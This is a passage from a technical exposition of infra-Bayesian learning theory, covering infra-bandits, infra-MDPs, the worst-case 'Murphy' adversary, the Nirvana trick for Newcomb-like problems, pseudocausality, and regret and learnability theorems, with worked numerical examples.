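Useful laws are built from small parts that repeat, because nobody could write down a separate credal set over infinite histories for every policy.

A bandit is an environment in which the distribution of each observation depends only on the action just taken, as with the bird's three levers. An infra-bandit replaces each of those distributions with a credal set. Suppose arm A causes a loss of 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and arm B does so with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The worst-case expected loss per turn is 0.4 for always choosing A and 0.6 for always choosing B, so the agent chooses A. An agent that used the midpoint of each interval would also choose A, because the midpoints are 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B. But if the interval for B were 0.1 to 0.45, its midpoint would be 0.275, and the midpoint agent would switch to B while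 the worst-case agent would still choose A.

An environment obeys this law as long as each arm's probability stays inside its interval on every turn, even if the probability changes from turn to turn or depends on what the agent has done before. Credal sets can also relate the probabilities of different observations. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi gives an infra-bandit in which one action makes two of three observations equally likely, without fixing how likely. If one of those two is a disaster, its probability can't exceed one half, and that may be a better guarantee than the other action offers.

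Most environments also have states that persist. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action. An infra-MDP assigns a credal set over next states to each state and action. Gelb calls it a "supra-MDP", because the worst case for losses is a supremum. Her example is a population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year, a conservation group can protect the tigers from poaching or do nothing. If it protects them, the probability of extinction that year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well connected the tigers' core subpopulations are, and is 0.08 at 50% connectivity and 0.2 at 25%. The group can't easily estimate connectivity, which also shifts with the supply of prey, so the law allows any probability from 0.08 to 0.2.

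Suppose each year of extinction adds a loss of 1, each year of management adds a loss of 0.2, and γ is 0.95. Managing every year has an expected total loss of 0.63. The expected total loss from doing nothing is 0.79 if the probability of extinction is always 0.2, and 0.60 if it is always 0.08. Under the worst-case rule, the group would manage, although doing nothing would be slightly better if connectivity always stayed at 50%.

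The same calculation works for any infra-MDP with finitely many states and actions. Write V(s) for the lowest worst-case loss that the agent can guarantee from state s, and T(s, a) for the credal set of next states. Then

V(s) = min over a of [ (1 − γ) ℓ(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ V(s′) ],

where ℓ(s, a) is the loss on the current turn and s′ is the next state. The agent picks an action, and then the worst distribution in the credal set determines how the process continues. Appel and Kosoy proved that one of the best policies always depends on the current state alone, as in an ordinary MDP. The environments that obey the law can be much less regular, since the probabilities of the next state may depend on the entire history as long as they stay within T(s, a).

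Infra-MDPs also arise when an agent simplifies an ordinary MDP that is too large to handle. Suppose the full model of the tigers has separate states for "extant and well connected" and "extant and fragmented", with extinction probabilities of 0.08 and 0.2 if the group does nothing. Merging them into a single state "extant" replaces these probabilities with the interval from 0.08 to 0.2, and the agent no longer needs to model how connectivity changes. The full process satisfies the simplified law, so any bound on a policy's loss under the law also holds in the full process.

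In an infra-POMDP (where "PO" stands for "partially observable"), the agent sees only an observation determined by the state, not the state itself. The rule that every second bit is 0 needs three hidden states: a free turn showing 0, a free turn showing 1, and a regular turn showing 0. A free turn always leads to the regular one, and the regular turn leads to the two free ones with any probabilities. A 0 may come from a free turn or a regular one, so the agent can't always tell the state from the latest bit. If the agent doesn't know whether the sequence begins with a free bit, the initial state has a credal set too.

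Gelb proves that every crisp causal law is equivalent to some infra-POMDP. In the construction, each hidden state pairs an environment that satisfies the law with the history so far. The only Knightian uncertainty is about which environment the process starts with, and all later transitions have ordinary probabilities. The construction usually requires infinitely many states, whereas the learning theorems assume finitely many. Some causal laws, however, do not come from any infra-MDP.

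### Murphy

Infra-Bayesians attribute the worst case to an imagined adversary called Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's whole policy in advance, including what the agent would do after histories that never occur. Murphy then chooses among the distributions the law allows to maximise the agent's total loss, but can't choose the outcomes themselves. If the agent chooses arm A, Murphy can set the probability of a loss to 0.4, but the loss still occurs only 40% of the time.

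Maximising the loss on each turn does not always maximise the total loss. Consider an agent that tries arms A and B alternately, 50 times each, and then sticks with the one that has caused fewer losses. If Murphy used the highest probability for each arm throughout, the agent would nearly always settle on A, and its expected total loss at γ = 0.999 would be about 0.41. Murphy can instead set the probability for B to 0.1 during the trial, which makes B look safer, and raise it to 0.6 once the agent has committed. This lowers the expected loss by 0.5 on each of the 50 turns with B during the trial but raises it by 0.2 on every turn afterwards, so the expected total loss rises to about 0.57.

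An agent certain of this law would choose A from the start, so the trick could not affect it. The trick can mislead an agent that considers several laws possible and must learn from experience which arm is safer. Matolcsi points out that this agent's policy must therefore protect it from being misled as well as from bad luck, and that policies that keep comparing the two arms throughout can do this.

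### The case for planning for the worst

If the true environment obeys a law Λ, the distribution it produces under policy π is one of those in Λ(π), so the agent's expected loss is at most E(π, Λ), the maximum over that set. This bound requires no assumption about the parts of the world that the law leaves open. An agent that chose by the best case would pick arm B because it might lose only 10% of the time, even though it might instead lose 60% of the time.

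Appel gives the general version, for an agent with many laws, in the comments on his and Kosoy's *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020). If the agent learns a class of laws, then as γ approaches one, it does at least as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing any one of the true laws in that class from the start.

Kosoy also claims that other decision rules reduce to the worst-case rule. This is true of a rule that blends the worst case with an average. For arm B, an agent that gave equal weight to the midpoint, 0.35, and the worst case, 0.6, would get 0.475. That is the worst case of a narrower interval, from 0.225 to 0.475, so the blended rule is the worst-case rule applied to a less pessimistic law. Rules that lean towards the best case don't reduce in this way, because shrinking the interval cannot represent a preference for more uncertainty.

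Another candidate rule is to minimise regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same distribution. In the original example, A could have a loss of 0.4 when B would have had 0.1, a regret of 0.3, and B could have a loss of 0.6 when A would have had 0.2, a regret of 0.4. This rule also picks A. A reader of Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) asked how it relates to the infra-Bayesian rule. The reply was that minimising regret works badly for learning, because even in an ordinary MDP an agent would need an infeasible amount of data to keep its regret low against an adversary.

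Under the most extreme law, which allows everything, every policy has a worst-case loss of 1. The law therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, and the agent's choice depends on its other laws. So the usual complaint that the worst-case rule is too pessimistic doesn't hold for this law, and neither does the worry of a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) that an agent that considers every possible environment will act as if it lived in the worst possible world and do crazy things.

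Pessimism leads to avoidable losses when a law allows a lot but not everything. If arm B always has a loss probability of 0.1, an agent that knows only the original intervals will choose A and lose up to 0.3 more per turn than necessary. But the agent may also have a narrower law under which B's loss probability never exceeds 0.2. Because that law is true in this environment, an agent that learns both laws will eventually lose no more than about 0.2 per turn. The 0.4 for A is also only an upper limit. As Appel and Kosoy note, an agent that has no real adversary will usually do better than its guarantee.

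The quality of this answer depends on the agent's collection of laws. A narrower law gives a stronger guarantee if it is true, but it is more likely to be false, and a false law guarantees nothing. An agent that knows only broad laws will keep assuming the worst about everything those laws leave open, even if the environment is benign.

### Environments that predict the agent

The environments in the examples so far respond to what the agent has done, but others respond to what it would do. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker decides whether to stop by predicting whether the traveller will pay, and no function of past actions and observations can capture that. A law could describe this dependence by listing, for each policy, what happens to an agent that follows it. But learning agents build their hypotheses turn by turn from each action and the observation that follows, and Kosoy told AXRP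 that "it will predict what I do" isn't a hypothesis of that kind.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. Omega, the predictor who bet against Bob, has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both boxes. The agent can't simulate Omega, so it has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, and its law starts from two environments. The table gives the agent's reward in dollars, so the worst case is now the lowest number.

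| Omega's prediction | Agent takes only the opaque box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1,000 |

Under this law the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Worst-case reasoning alone doesn't help it, because Murphy can choose the prediction regardless of the agent's policy.

Appel and Kosoy solve this with what they call the Nirvana trick. For each policy π′ that Omega might predict, there is an ordinary environment that behaves as if the agent's policy were π′. They add a rule to each of these environments that if the agent ever takes an action π′ would not have taken, it enters a state called Nirvana and receives an infinite reward. The table's 1,001,000 and 0 both become infinite, since they come from false predictions. Taking only the opaque box now has a worst case of $1,000,000 and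 taking both has a worst case of $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

Murphy can still make any prediction, but a false one gives the agent infinite reward, called Nirvana, so Murphy has to predict correctly. Each environment in the set reacts only to actions, but the outcome can depend on the policy because Murphy sees the policy before choosing the environment. Experience never contradicts the agent's belief about Nirvana, because Omega never predicts wrongly and the agent therefore never reaches a point where Nirvana should occur. If the agent plays the game repeatedly with this law among its hypotheses, it can learn to take one box, as it did in a computer test described later.

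Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, also recommends taking one box, and a reader of the *Distillation* asked whether the Nirvana trick was just that theory. The two give different answers in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Evidential decision theory refuses once the coin has come up heads, because by then paying can only lose $100. Under the law with Nirvana, if Omega wrongly predicts that a paying agent would refuse, there is a one-half chance that the agent's payment will contradict the prediction and lead to Nirvana. The worst case for a policy of paying is therefore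 a correct prediction, worth $4,950, so the agent pays.

Evidential decision theory fails again in another case, but causal decision theory succeeds. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it takes both of Newcomb's boxes. In this case, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory pays. But a policy of paying costs 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. Gelb shows that the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

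### How large the reward has to be

The infinite reward works only for deterministic policies. Suppose the agent could toss a private coin to decide between one box and two. The coin would contradict Omega's prediction half the time, so the expected reward would be infinite. Tossing the coin would then look better than any other policy, even though a good predictor could handle it in reality. Because Appel and Kosoy treat any coin as part of the environment, Omega only has to predict the decision to toss it, not how it will land.

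Infinite rewards also complicate the mathematics. For instance, the signed measures from the theory of updating could assign Nirvana a negative weight, making the agent's expected reward minus infinity. Nirvana can instead give the highest ordinary reward, 1, on every turn once the agent reaches it. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses the infinite version because it covers more decision problems, but describes the finite one as more elegant and closer to learning theory.

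With a finite reward, Murphy may find a false prediction worth the risk. Suppose a correct prediction gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per turn. A false one gives it 0 per turn, but each turn has a 1% chance of exposing the mistake, and the agent then receives 1 per turn for ever. If Murphy predicts falsely throughout, the agent's expected total reward is

0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ).

At γ = 0.9 this value is 0.09, below 0.5, so Murphy prefers the false prediction and the law no longer describes a reliable predictor. At γ = 0.999 it is 0.91, and Murphy has to predict correctly. The finite reward therefore fails when the agent would expose a mistake only very rarely or far in the future, relative to its effective lifespan. As γ approaches one, any fixed positive chance of exposure per turn is enough to make Murphy predict correctly.

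Later work removed the need for a special reward. On AXRP, Kosoy explained that the credal set of next states can be empty after a false prediction, meaning that the hypothesis rules the event out as a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the infinite reward doesn't have to be stipulated. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* avoids infinities by using distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one. The missing probability is the probability of a contradiction and contributes no loss. Since losses are never negative, this is also the best possible outcome for the agent. Looking back, Appel wrote that what had seemed a "weird hack" now follows directly from the mathematics.

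### Pseudocausality

Every version of the trick depends on the agent being able to expose a false prediction, which it can't always do in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, would take only that box. The best policy is to take only the full box, which earns $1,000,000. But Murphy can have Omega predict that the agent would take both boxes and leave the second one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can never prove Omega wrong. Whatever it would have done with a full box, the most it can guarantee is the $1,000 it gets by taking both boxes when the second is empty. It comes to expect an empty box and has no reason to prefer either choice on seeing a full one.

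Suppose instead that Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. If the agent would in fact take only the empty box, seeing it empty would prove the prediction wrong, so Murphy has to fill it. The agent sees the full box, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,001,000.

The two cases differ in whether they satisfy pseudocausality, a condition that fails when some worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. In the first variant, a policy of taking both boxes when the second is full leaves that box empty, so the agent never faces the situation where the policy goes wrong. Gelb states a theorem that, for pseudocausal decision problems, the lowest loss under the corresponding law approaches the lowest loss in the problem itself as γ approaches one, and policies that are best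 in that limit under the law are also best in the problem. The theorem covers Newcomb's original problem, counterfactual mugging and the termites.

Parfit's hitchhiker fails the condition if the driver never makes a mistake. A driver who expects the traveller not to pay leaves him in the desert, where he can't show that he would have paid. Appel's version meets the condition because the driver is right only 99% of the time. Similarly, if Omega sometimes fills the second transparent box by accident, an agent that would take only the full box can sometimes prove a false prediction wrong. If the chance of an accident is 1% per game, the chance that false predictions in 500 successive games all go unexposed is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In a single game the agent is still indifferent about what to do with a full box, but over many games taking only the full box becomes the better policy.

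Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality may be a reasonable standard of fairness for decision problems. Under this standard, an environment may punish an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done had a coin landed differently, but not for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. She also described two ways around the condition on AXRP. One is to give such situations an infinitesimal probability, which makes the mathematics much harder. The other is to make the agent's actions slightly random, so that Omega has to predict the agent's intention before the noise is added, and there is always some chance that a false prediction will be exposed. Learning algorithms often add such noise anyway in order to explore, but she found the solution a little hacky and knew of no deeper reason for it.

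## Regret and learnability as the discount rate approaches one

### Regret against a law

An agent that knew one law of its environment from the start, and nothing else, could choose the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss under that law. Write V(Λ) for this lowest value, which is the minimum of E(π′, Λ) over all policies π′. The regret of a policy π under Λ is the amount by which its own worst case exceeds it:

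Reg(π, Λ) = E(π, Λ) − V(Λ).

In one infra-bandit, arm A causes a loss with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and arm B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. Always choosing A achieves V = 0.4, so its regret is zero. Always choosing B has a worst case of 0.6, so its regret is 0.2. These figures depend only on the policy and the law, so they stay the same even if B's true probability is always 0.1, which makes B the better arm. If the law is an ordinary environment, the formula gives the ordinary regret.

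Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with the law's own guarantee, a deliberately modest benchmark. Work on learning against an adversary usually compares the agent with the best single choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025) avoid that comparison in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, citing an earlier theorem that for some families of infra-MDPs, the lowest achievable regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of turns in an episode. This lower bound does not apply to regret against the law's guarantee.

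### Why the discount rate approaches one

As γ approaches one, the regret from any fixed number of harmless tests approaches zero, as it did for the bird with three levers. But the chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from those tests stays the same, so an agent with a longer lifespan should test more. Suppose one of two levers causes a loss with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It alternates between them for a while and then sticks with the one that has caused fewer losses. The table gives its regret, averaged over the two possibilities.

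| Test turns | Regret at γ = 0.99 | Regret at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.002 |

After 20 tests the agent settles on the wrong lever about 19% of the time, and that keeps its regret near 0.037 however long it lives. With an effective lifespan of 100 turns, 200 tests would use up most of its life. With a lifespan of 10,000 turns they cost very little and almost eliminate the mistake. (These levers have fixed probabilities. Against Murphy, a single trial period would not be enough.)

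The definition of learning therefore allows a different policy for each discount rate. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that

Reg(π_γ, Λ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every law Λ in the class.

The same family has to work for every law, because the agent doesn't know in advance which ones are true. Regret may fall faster under some laws than under others.

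The laws must stay fixed as γ approaches one, although the policies may depend on γ. If laws could vary with γ, a law could give a large reward to any agent that accepted losses for the first half of its effective lifespan. An agent would need 1/(2(1 − γ)) turns to test whether the reward arrives, and the total weight of those turns stays at about 0.39 as γ approaches one, so the loss from testing would not vanish. If the reward instead arrives after a fixed 10,000 turns, the loss from waiting does vanish. Even with fixed laws, some classes are not learnable, for instance when the agent's first move can have permanent consequences that it cannot foresee.

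### What low regret guarantees

If the true environment μ obeys a law Λ in the class, the agent's expected loss is no higher than its worst case under Λ. By the definition of regret,

E(π, μ) ≤ E(π, Λ) = V(Λ) + Reg(π, Λ).

If the agent follows a family of policies that learns the class, the last term vanishes as γ approaches one. Appel described this guarantee for an agent with many laws. The agent never has to identify μ or even conclude that Λ is true.

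An environment usually obeys many laws at once. The bound holds for each of them, so it holds for the most favourable:

E(π, μ) ≤ min [ V(Λ) + Reg(π, Λ) ], with the minimum over all laws in the class that μ obeys.

Appel and Kosoy state the same bound for rewards over a fixed number of rounds, with infra-bandits as the hypotheses. An algorithm with low regret on every infra-bandit in the class earns an average reward comparable to or above the highest reward guaranteed by any true infra-bandit in the class.

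The game of guessing bits, where a wrong guess gives a loss of 1 and passing gives a loss of 0.4, is an example. For γ close to one, the law that allows any bits has V = 0.4, since the agent can do no better than pass every time. The law that every second bit is 0 has V = 0.2, and the law that every third bit is 0 has V = 0.27. If the sequence obeys all three laws, an agent that learns them will lose at most about 0.2 per turn.

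An agent that combined the last two laws would need to pass on only a third of the turns, and would lose 0.13. But the bound guarantees 0.13 only if the class includes a further law that contains both regularities. An agent that relied on the zeros at every second position, and passed on all other turns, would lose 0.2. This satisfies the bounds for both laws, so an agent can learn each law separately without combining them.

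A credal set gives a guarantee of a simple kind. It promises the same minimum performance in every environment that obeys the law, and nothing in any other. More general infradistributions can promise a different minimum in each environment. In terms of rewards, if an infradistribution contains the a-measure (λμ, b), then W(f) is at most λE_μ(f) + b, so

E_μ(f) ≥ (W(f) − b)/λ.

In the coin game, after the agent that says "tails" on tails had seen heads, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both had a weight of 1, but COPY had a b of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS had a b of 0. Saying "tails" on heads had a worst-case expectation of 0.5. It guaranteed an expected future reward of at least 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS but only 0 in COPY, where the agent had already secured its b of 0.5 on the tails branch.

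Kosoy has claimed that hypotheses of this kind can express nearly any guarantee one might want. A designer might have a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected reward for every possible environment, and want a policy that meets the strictest requirement any policy can meet. According to Kosoy, under mild conditions on the list, there is a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose optimal policies are exactly the ones the designer wants. The theorem was unpublished when Kosoy described it, so readers can't check what the conditions are.

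### An optimal policy exists

An agent with a prior ζ over a countable class of laws can rank policies by the prior-weighted average of their worst-case expected losses, which is the sum of ζ(Λ) · E(π, Λ) over all laws Λ. A policy is infra-Bayes-optimal if it minimises this average. As in the Bayesian case, such a policy also minimises the prior-weighted average of the regrets.

Some policy attains the lowest value when the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the laws come from sets of environments. This needs proof because a set of values may have no lowest member, just as there is no smallest number above zero, and for every policy there could then be a slightly better one. The proof rests on two facts.

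The first is continuity. If two policies agree on everything they would do in the first n turns, they produce the same distribution over those turns in any environment. Their losses can differ only afterwards, and the later turns have total weight γⁿ. So their expected losses differ by at most γⁿ in every environment. The same bound therefore holds for their worst cases under every law and for the average of those worst cases. At γ = 0.99, two policies that agree for 1,000 turns have values within 0.00005 of each other.

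The second is compactness, which means that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a single policy. Later members of the subsequence agree with that policy for more and more turns. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies in the original sequence share one. Among these, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first observation. Repeating this argument for the third turn and every later one gives the subsequence.

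We can choose the original sequence of policies so that their values approach the infimum over all policies. By continuity, the subsequence's limit has that value, so it is optimal. There may be several optimal policies.

The argument works for any fixed γ below one and doesn't assume that the class is learnable. An agent whose hypotheses include unforeseeable permanent consequences still has an optimal policy, but that policy isn't guaranteed to have low regret. Kosoy regards this as one of the theory's Bayesian features, which it combines with long-run guarantees like those of frequentist statistics.

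### From finite classes to countable ones

A countable class of laws is learnable if every finite subset of it is. This is useful because a finite class is much easier to handle. The agent has finitely many possibilities to tell apart, and with a long enough life it has time to test them all.

To prove it, list the laws as Λ₁, Λ₂, Λ₃, .... For each n, some family of policies learns the first n laws. Since there are only n of them, there is a threshold γₙ above which the policies in this family have regret below 1/n on all n laws. The thresholds can be chosen to increase towards one. At discount rate γ, the combined agent finds the largest n whose threshold is below γ and follows the policy for the first n laws. As γ approaches one, n grows without limit. Any particular law, say the 40th, is eventually among the first n and stays there. From then on, the regret under that law is below 1/n,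 which tends to zero.

The construction can be extremely slow. Suppose that reaching a regret of 1/n on the first n laws takes an effective lifespan of 10ⁿ turns. An agent with a lifespan of 10,000 turns then has a regret below 0.25 on four laws and no guarantee on the fifth. This method needs ten billion turns to reduce the agent's regret to 0.1, even on the first law. A better method may well exist, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

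### Averaged regret and regret on each law

The optimal policy minimises an average, while learnability concerns every law separately. A third theorem connects the two. Call a prior non-dogmatic if it gives every law in the class a positive probability, which is possible only if the class is countable. Write R(π) for the prior-weighted average of the regrets:

R(π) = ζ(Λ₁) Reg(π, Λ₁) + ζ(Λ₂) Reg(π, Λ₂) + …

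For a non-dogmatic prior and any family of policies, R(π_γ) tends to zero as γ approaches one if and only if the regret on every law in the class also tends to zero.

One direction is immediate. Regret is never negative, so no single term can exceed the whole sum. Dividing by the prior probability gives

Reg(π, Λ) ≤ R(π)/ζ(Λ),

and if R(π) tends to zero, so does the right-hand side. This step fails for a law with zero prior probability, because the average ignores it completely.

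The difficulty in the other direction is that there may be infinitely many laws, with regrets that fall at different speeds. Suppose we want the average below 0.01. The prior probabilities add up to one, so some finite number of laws, perhaps the first 300, have a combined probability above 0.995. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so no regret can exceed 1, and the remaining laws add at most 0.005 to the average. Beyond some discount rate, the first 300 regrets are all below 0.005, so their weighted sum is too. The total is then below 0.01, and the same argument works for any other positive target.

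The fourth theorem follows from the third. It states that if a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior is non-dogmatic, then infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Learnability means that some family of policies has vanishing regret on every law, so by the third theorem the family's averaged regret also vanishes. At each γ, the optimal policy's averaged regret is no higher than the family's, so it vanishes too. By the other direction of the third theorem, the optimal policies' regret then vanishes on every law.

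An agent that minimises its prior-weighted loss will learn whatever can be learned from its class, without anyone having to find the learning family. But finding a policy that exactly minimises this loss usually takes an infeasible amount of computation, even in the ordinary Bayesian theory. Researchers therefore prefer theorems that apply to every policy with low regret, since a practical algorithm might meet that condition.

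### How the guarantee depends on the prior

The inequality in the third theorem also shows that the guarantee is weaker for laws with lower prior probability. If the averaged regret is 0.002 and a law has a prior probability of 1/50, the regret on that law could be as high as 0.002 × 50 = 0.1. This happens if the policy has zero regret on every other law. If the prior probability is 1/1,000, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret never exceeds 1.

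Combining this with the bound for the most favourable law gives

E(π, μ) ≤ min [ V(Λ) + R(π)/ζ(Λ) ], over the laws that μ obeys.

A precise law has a lower V, but a prior that favours simple hypotheses will often give it a lower probability. The next table shows the bounds from three laws for the game with the bits as the averaged regret falls. All three laws are true of the same sequence, and the other laws in the class have the rest of the prior probability.

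| Law | V | Prior probability | Bound at R = 0.002 | Bound at R = 0.0002 | Bound at R = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bits are possible | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Every second bit is 0 | 0.2 | 1/50 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.201 |
| Three bits in every four are 0 | 0.1 | 1/1,000 | 2.100 | 0.300 | 0.120 |

At first the second law gives the best guarantee, and the most precise law gives none. By the last column, the most precise law gives a better guarantee than the second. For any finite set of true laws, the one with the lowest V eventually gives the best guarantee, but this can take a very long time. If each extra bit in a law's description halves its prior probability, a law that needs 20 bits has a probability of about one in a million. To guarantee a regret of 0.1 on that law in this way, the averaged regret has to fall below one ten-millionth.

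### The dispute over a prior on laws

A reader commenting on Gelb's 2025 exposition of learnability found the construction of the averaged regret odd. It has three layers: the prior gives probabilities to laws, each law leaves the agent with Knightian uncertainty over a set of distributions, and each distribution gives probabilities to outcomes. The reader accepted the inner two layers but asked why an agent should treat the choice of law as a matter of chance and then assume the worst about everything inside it.

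Kosoy replied that classical learning theory already uses both averaged regret and worst-case regret, and that the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. If an agent judges policies by the prior-weighted average of their worst cases, the averaged regret is the difference between its result and that of an agent that already knew the right hypothesis, so it is a natural measure of how well the agent learns.

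The theory also doesn't depend on a prior. Kosoy pointed out that the research papers prove uniform bounds, which hold for every hypothesis in the class at once; Appel and Kosoy's paper is an example. But a uniform bound is usually possible only if the class limits the complexity of its hypotheses, since complex hypotheses take longer to learn. Without such a limit, the bound on each hypothesis has to depend on its complexity, and dividing by a prior probability is one way to do this.

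The agent could also have Knightian uncertainty about the prior. It would then have a credal set of priors and measure a policy by its highest averaged regret over that set. Suppose a policy has a regret of 0.02 on one law and 0.10 on another. A single prior that weights them equally gives 0.06. A credal set containing every prior gives 0.10, which is the uniform measure. If the set contains only the priors that give the second law a probability between 0.2 and 0.75, the result is 0.08. Averaged regret and worst-case regret are therefore the extreme cases of this definition, where the set contains one prior or every prior. Another reader had expected the theory to include Knightian uncertainty at every level from the outset.

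The first reader was satisfied about the uniform bounds but asked what could justify a probability distribution over laws, given that an agent uses laws because the truth lies outside anything it can describe. Kosoy answered that the class probably contains a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth, which leaves out detail but contains nothing false. One could start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones. This prior would be far too demanding to compute with, but replacing each description with a manageable law that coarsens it would produce a prior over laws. Alternatively, one can regard the prior as a way to force the policy to have low regret on most hypotheses, with a looser requirement on the complex ones.

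The second interpretation seems easier to defend. At most one complete description of the world can be true, so it makes sense to ask how probable each one is, but several laws can be true at once. All three laws in the table are true of the same sequence. The first is true of every sequence, yet its weight is only 1/2, so the weights can't be the probabilities that the laws are true. They make more sense as a record of how much regret the agent will tolerate on each law.

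Pathak, another commenter, proposed a simpler theory without laws. The agent would keep ordinary environments as its hypotheses, measure ordinary regret in each one, and put a credal set of priors on top. This would give the usual Bayesian regret if the set contained a single prior and the usual worst-case regret if it contained every prior. Kosoy objected that this does not address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed.

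In the bit game, ordinary regret compares the agent with someone who knows the entire sequence and loses nothing. Suppose the class contains every sequence in which every second bit is 0. If the free bits were fair coin flips, no policy could lose less than 0.4 on average on each free turn, so every policy has regret of about 0.2 or more on at least one sequence. This remains true as γ approaches one, so the agent never learns the class under worst-case regret. A smaller class, such as the sequences that a short program can generate, might be learnable, but the guarantee would not cover sequences outside it. Regret against the law compares the agent with someone who knows only that every second bit is 0. That person also has to pass on the free turns, so the agent can eventually do as well.

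## Which classes of hypotheses can be learned

### A choice that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent's first action is to go left or right. In environment E, going left brings a loss of 0 on every turn, and going right brings a loss of 1 on every turn. In environment F, these losses are swapped. The agent's later actions don't affect its losses in either environment.

The lowest achievable loss is 0 in both environments, so a policy's regret is its expected loss. If the policy goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in E and p in F. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A policy that doesn't randomise has a regret of 1 in one of the two environments. The discount rate doesn't affect this, because a loss of 1 on every turn has a normalised total of 1 whatever γ is. So no family of policies has vanishing regret in both environments, and the class is not learnable. Every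 ordinary environment is also a law, so the example also applies to infra-Bayesian agents.

The agent learns with certainty which environment it is in after a single observation, but by then it is too late. If the prior assigns probability 0.4 to E and 0.6 to F, the Bayes-optimal policy is to go right, and its averaged regret is 0.4 for every γ.

Learning theorists call a situation like this a trap. A short mistake causes a loss that the agent can never recover, so its regret stays above some fixed level even as γ approaches one. Whether a trap prevents learning depends on the whole class. A class containing only E is learnable, since the policy of going left has no regret. The class of both environments would also be learnable if the agent could first spend ten turns reading a sign that identifies the right direction, since the loss from those turns goes to zero as γ approaches one.

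Replacing E and F with a single law that allows either would also make the example learnable, but only because every deterministic policy would then have a worst-case loss of 1 and therefore zero regret, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to act when there may be traps. Matolcsi calls this a big open question and points out that the real world is full of traps, such as death. Infra-Bayesianism was never meant to solve this problem, because it arises even when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The positive results all rely on an assumption that keeps mistakes recoverable. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no brief mistake does too much harm under any hypothesis in it.

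### Infra-bandits

An infra-bandit has no memory, so a bad choice on one turn does not restrict what the agent can do on the next. Every class of infra-bandits with a given finite set of arms is learnable, which a simple policy is enough to prove. The agent plays the arm with the lowest average loss so far, except on occasional test turns, when it tries the next arm in rotation. The tests become rarer but never stop. If they fall on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they take up 10 of the first 100 turns but only 100 of the first 10,000.

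Each arm has a worst-case expected loss per turn under the true law. Let c be the lowest of these losses, and call the arm that has it the safe arm. Always playing the safe arm guarantees an expected loss of at most c per turn, and Murphy can prevent any policy from guaranteeing less, so V = c. The proof that the agent's regret vanishes has four steps.

1. The agent tests the safe arm without limit, and its expected loss is at most c each time. By the law of large numbers, its average loss eventually falls below c + ε and stays there, for any positive ε and whatever Murphy does.
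2. On every ordinary turn after that, the agent's chosen arm has the lowest average, so this average is also below c + ε.
3. When the agent last chose a given arm on an ordinary turn, the arm's total loss was therefore less than c + ε per play. Only that turn and later tests can have added more. Since tests take up a vanishing share of the turns, the average loss over all turns ends up at most c + ε.
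4. The discounted total is a weighted average of the average losses over the first turn, the first two turns, the first three and so on. As γ approaches one, nearly all the weight moves to long stretches, so the limit is at most c + ε as well. Since ε can be as small as we like, the regret tends to zero.

The policy doesn't use a list of laws, so the same policy learns all infra-bandits with those arms. It also doesn't need to randomise, because under an infra-bandit law Murphy can't put a loss of 1 on the safe arm each time the agent chooses it. If the benchmark were the best arm in hindsight, not randomising would be a serious weakness, because an adversary who can foresee each choice could put a loss of 1 on the chosen arm and 0 on all the others.

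### Why feigned kindness doesn't pay

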